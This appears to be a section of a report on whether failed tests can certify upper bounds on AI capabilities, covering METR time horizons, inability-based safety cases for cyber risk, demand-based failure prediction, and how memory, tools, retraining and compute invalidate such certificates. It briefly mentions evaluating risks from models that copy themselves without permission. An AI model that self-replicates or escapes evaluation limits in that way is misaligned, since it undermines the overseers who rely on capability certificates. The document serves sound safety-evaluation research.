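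In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

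Failures like these are a difficult basis for a certificate because they are slow to collect in large numbers. Someone has to read every attempt, and METR's staff would need a long time to read 300 evaluation designs. The difficulty of judging answers also gives some protection, since a user who can't easily recognise a good answer can't simply retry until one appears.

### Arguments from inability

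Developers already use failed tests as evidence that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, and industries such as aviation and nuclear energy have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on an inability argument, which claims that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out such an argument for cyberattacks:

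1. Describe a way in which the system could cause harm. For example, it might help someone without technical training to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. Choose tasks that stand in for this ability, such as exercises in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a target computer. Set the pass mark by measuring how non-experts and apprentices do without the system.
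3. Test the system with better prompts, extra tools and additional training until further effort brings little improvement. Show that it stays below the pass mark.

Goemans and colleagues advise starting with the easiest routes to harm. They reason that a system that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to be a concern for more sophisticated ones. This inference holds for a system that is perfectly general in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' sense, but a system with uneven abilities might fail to help with the simple attack and still help with a difficult one.

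They also list ways the argument could go wrong. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly on. A government might train the system on secret data about software flaws, and the evaluators wouldn't have that data. Nobody can test for unknown kinds of attack, so developers would have to watch for those after release. Setting the pass mark cautiously low leaves room for some of these errors.

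The template is a proof of concept, and Goemans and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee safety. Some of its steps are assumptions without evidence, such as the claim that the only things that matter about the substitute tasks are which ones are chosen and what their pass marks are. It also treats every claim as either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could attach probabilities. Probabilities would show how doubts about individual claims add up. In a calculation made for this report, an argument needs five claims, each 90 per cent likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 59 per cent. If nobody knows how they depend on one another, the verifier can be sure only that the probability is at least 50 per cent.

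### Predicting failure from a task's demands

A verifier would have a stronger case with a reason to expect the system to fail on tasks it has never attempted. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to provide such a reason by rating questions and models on the same 18 scales. The scales include logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, and run from 0 to "5 or above". GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of five people.

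A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. In a made-up example from their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues consider a system with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of those abilities, in the same order. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low, however high its third is. Unlike a G-score, this profile of abilities doesn't change when another company releases a new model.

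To test how well a question's demands predict whether a language model will answer it correctly, researchers trained a statistical model on the demand ratings and the answers of 15 language models. The statistical model's accuracy is the probability that it predicted a higher chance of success for a question the language model got right than for one the language model got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

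| Questions | Accuracy | Average error in the predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used to train the predictor | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

This validation is much better than any inability argument has had, but it supports using the predictor to rank questions by difficulty, not to set upper bounds. On new benchmarks, the predictor puts one pair of questions in four in the wrong order. Its average error is 4 percentage points, so a predicted success rate of 1 per cent can't establish that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

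Prediction is also weakest for the hardest tasks, which matter most to a verifier. The battery has few questions at level 5, and the best models still answered many of them correctly. Anything harder receives the same label, so the predictor has no way to separate a level 5 question from one that would belong at level 9. To fit each model's ability curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with success set to zero, and give it half the total weight. The curves therefore show strong models failing at extremely demanding tasks partly because the method assumes it. The 15 models included OpenAI's o1 but none of the current frontier models, and the questions did not test agents that use tools.

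A predicted failure at least comes with a cause, so the verifier knows what changes to watch for. For example, a system that fails because it can't hold enough information may stop failing if it is given a memory.

### Certified parts in an uncertified whole

An example from the theory of computation shows how much memory can add to a machine's abilities. The machine is a controller with a fixed number of internal states and a stack, a memory in which it can add or remove symbols only at the top. The textbook result is that this machine is not a universal computer, but adding a second stack can make it one. Both parts of the result have short proofs, worked out here.

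With one stack, a verifier can always find out whether the machine will halt:

1. Choose a state and a top symbol. Until the machine removes that symbol, it can't see anything underneath, so what it does up to then depends only on the state and the symbol.
2. Either it halts, or it removes the symbol and ends up in some new state, or it runs forever without doing either.
3. Make a table of all pairs of states and symbols. Fill in the pairs that halt or remove the symbol at once. Then go through the table repeatedly and fill in every pair whose outcome follows from entries already there.
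4. When a pass adds nothing new, all the remaining pairs run forever. With 100 states and ten symbols there are 1,000 pairs, so this takes at most 1,001 passes.
5. For any starting stack, look up the top symbol, then look up the next symbol with the new state, and continue downwards. A special symbol that the machine never removes marks the bottom.

If one-stack machines could run every program, this table would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so they are not universal.

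With two stacks, the controller can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the current position, with the nearest on top. The other holds the current symbol and everything to its right. To move right, the controller removes the current symbol from the right-hand stack and puts its replacement on the left-hand one. Moving left reverses this. The machine can run any program, so no method can decide for every such machine whether it halts. A verifier could have certified the one-stack machine, and a second stack does nothing by itself, but neither fact limits what the machine can do with both stacks.

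Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a deterministic language model with limited input length is equivalent to a machine with finitely many states. He connected one such model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory without changing its weights, using simple text-matching rules to pass strings between the two. He then wrote prompts that made the model carry out the steps of a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Only 29 different prompts could arise, so he was able to prove that the combined system is computationally universal by checking the model's response to each one. Some of the models he tried could not do this, and he couldn't get reliable answers to "if, then, else" instructions.

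*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the need for external text-matching rules weakens the 2023 result. It also argues that a language model can be universal without added memory, because it is enough for the model to produce text piece by piece, with earlier output serving as later input.

A computer with no program is universal but can't do anything useful, so universality doesn't imply general intelligence. In Schuurmans' construction, the model only picks the next instruction, and any intelligence would have to come from the program in the memory. Real memories are also finite, although they have too many states for anyone to examine. The result still means that a certificate for a model alone stops applying once someone attaches a memory, even if the weights stay the same.

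Tools and retraining have the same effect. A model that can run code has access to a universal computer, and one with a web browser can look up knowledge that its weights lack. Further training can add such knowledge to the weights. Goemans and colleagues note that tools, harnesses and additional training can improve a model's performance dramatically.

More computation can also raise a system's ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50 per cent time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it answers without written reasoning. METR's lowest estimate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they can only be compared roughly, but a certificate based on Astra's answers without written reasoning would clearly not cover Astra when it can use written reasoning.

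### What a certificate has to fix

Each of these changes can invalidate a bound, so a certificate has to specify the system in enough detail for anyone to notice them. The following requirements, derived in this report, are in addition to specifying the task distribution, the prompts and the scoring rule.

| Item | What the certificate must specify | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An exact copy that anyone can identify | Any further training |
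| Tools | A complete list, including other models | A new tool, or a new version of an old one |
| Memory | Its size, its contents at the start and when it resets | A larger memory, or contents from another source |
| Compute | Limits on reasoning, attempts and parallel copies | A higher limit |
| Expiry date | The last day on which anyone may rely on the certificate | The date itself |

Memory is the most awkward item because its contents change in normal use. After keeping notes for a year, a system may behave quite differently from how it did when it was tested. The verifier must either cover everything the memory could contain or require that the memory be reset.

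An expiry date is needed even when everything else is fixed. Frozen weights don't improve with age, but users find better prompts and ask for different things, and for a bare model other people keep building better harnesses. One way to choose the date is to divide the safety margin by the speed of progress. Suppose tests show that a model's horizon is at most 40 hours and the threshold is 160 hours. The horizon would have to double twice to reach the threshold. Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months, so this would take eight months. That rate comes from successive new models, so the horizon of a model with fixed weights should grow more slowly.

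Such forecasts can still be badly wrong. The team that tested Astra without written reasoning had used data up to April 2026 to predict that horizons of this kind could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, released in September 2026, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes. A cautious verifier would therefore set an earlier date than the calculated one.

A slightly different model may not always need a full new round of tests. METR had judged that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves without permission. It extended this judgement to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it saw no important change in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded, and because its horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes was in line with the trend. This saves work, but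 each extension depends on a judgement that the change is small, and several small changes can add up to a large one.

An expiry date also works only if someone can withdraw the system. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an openly released model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. A certificate for such a model would have to cover every tool, memory and training run that anyone might ever add, which no set of failed tests can do.
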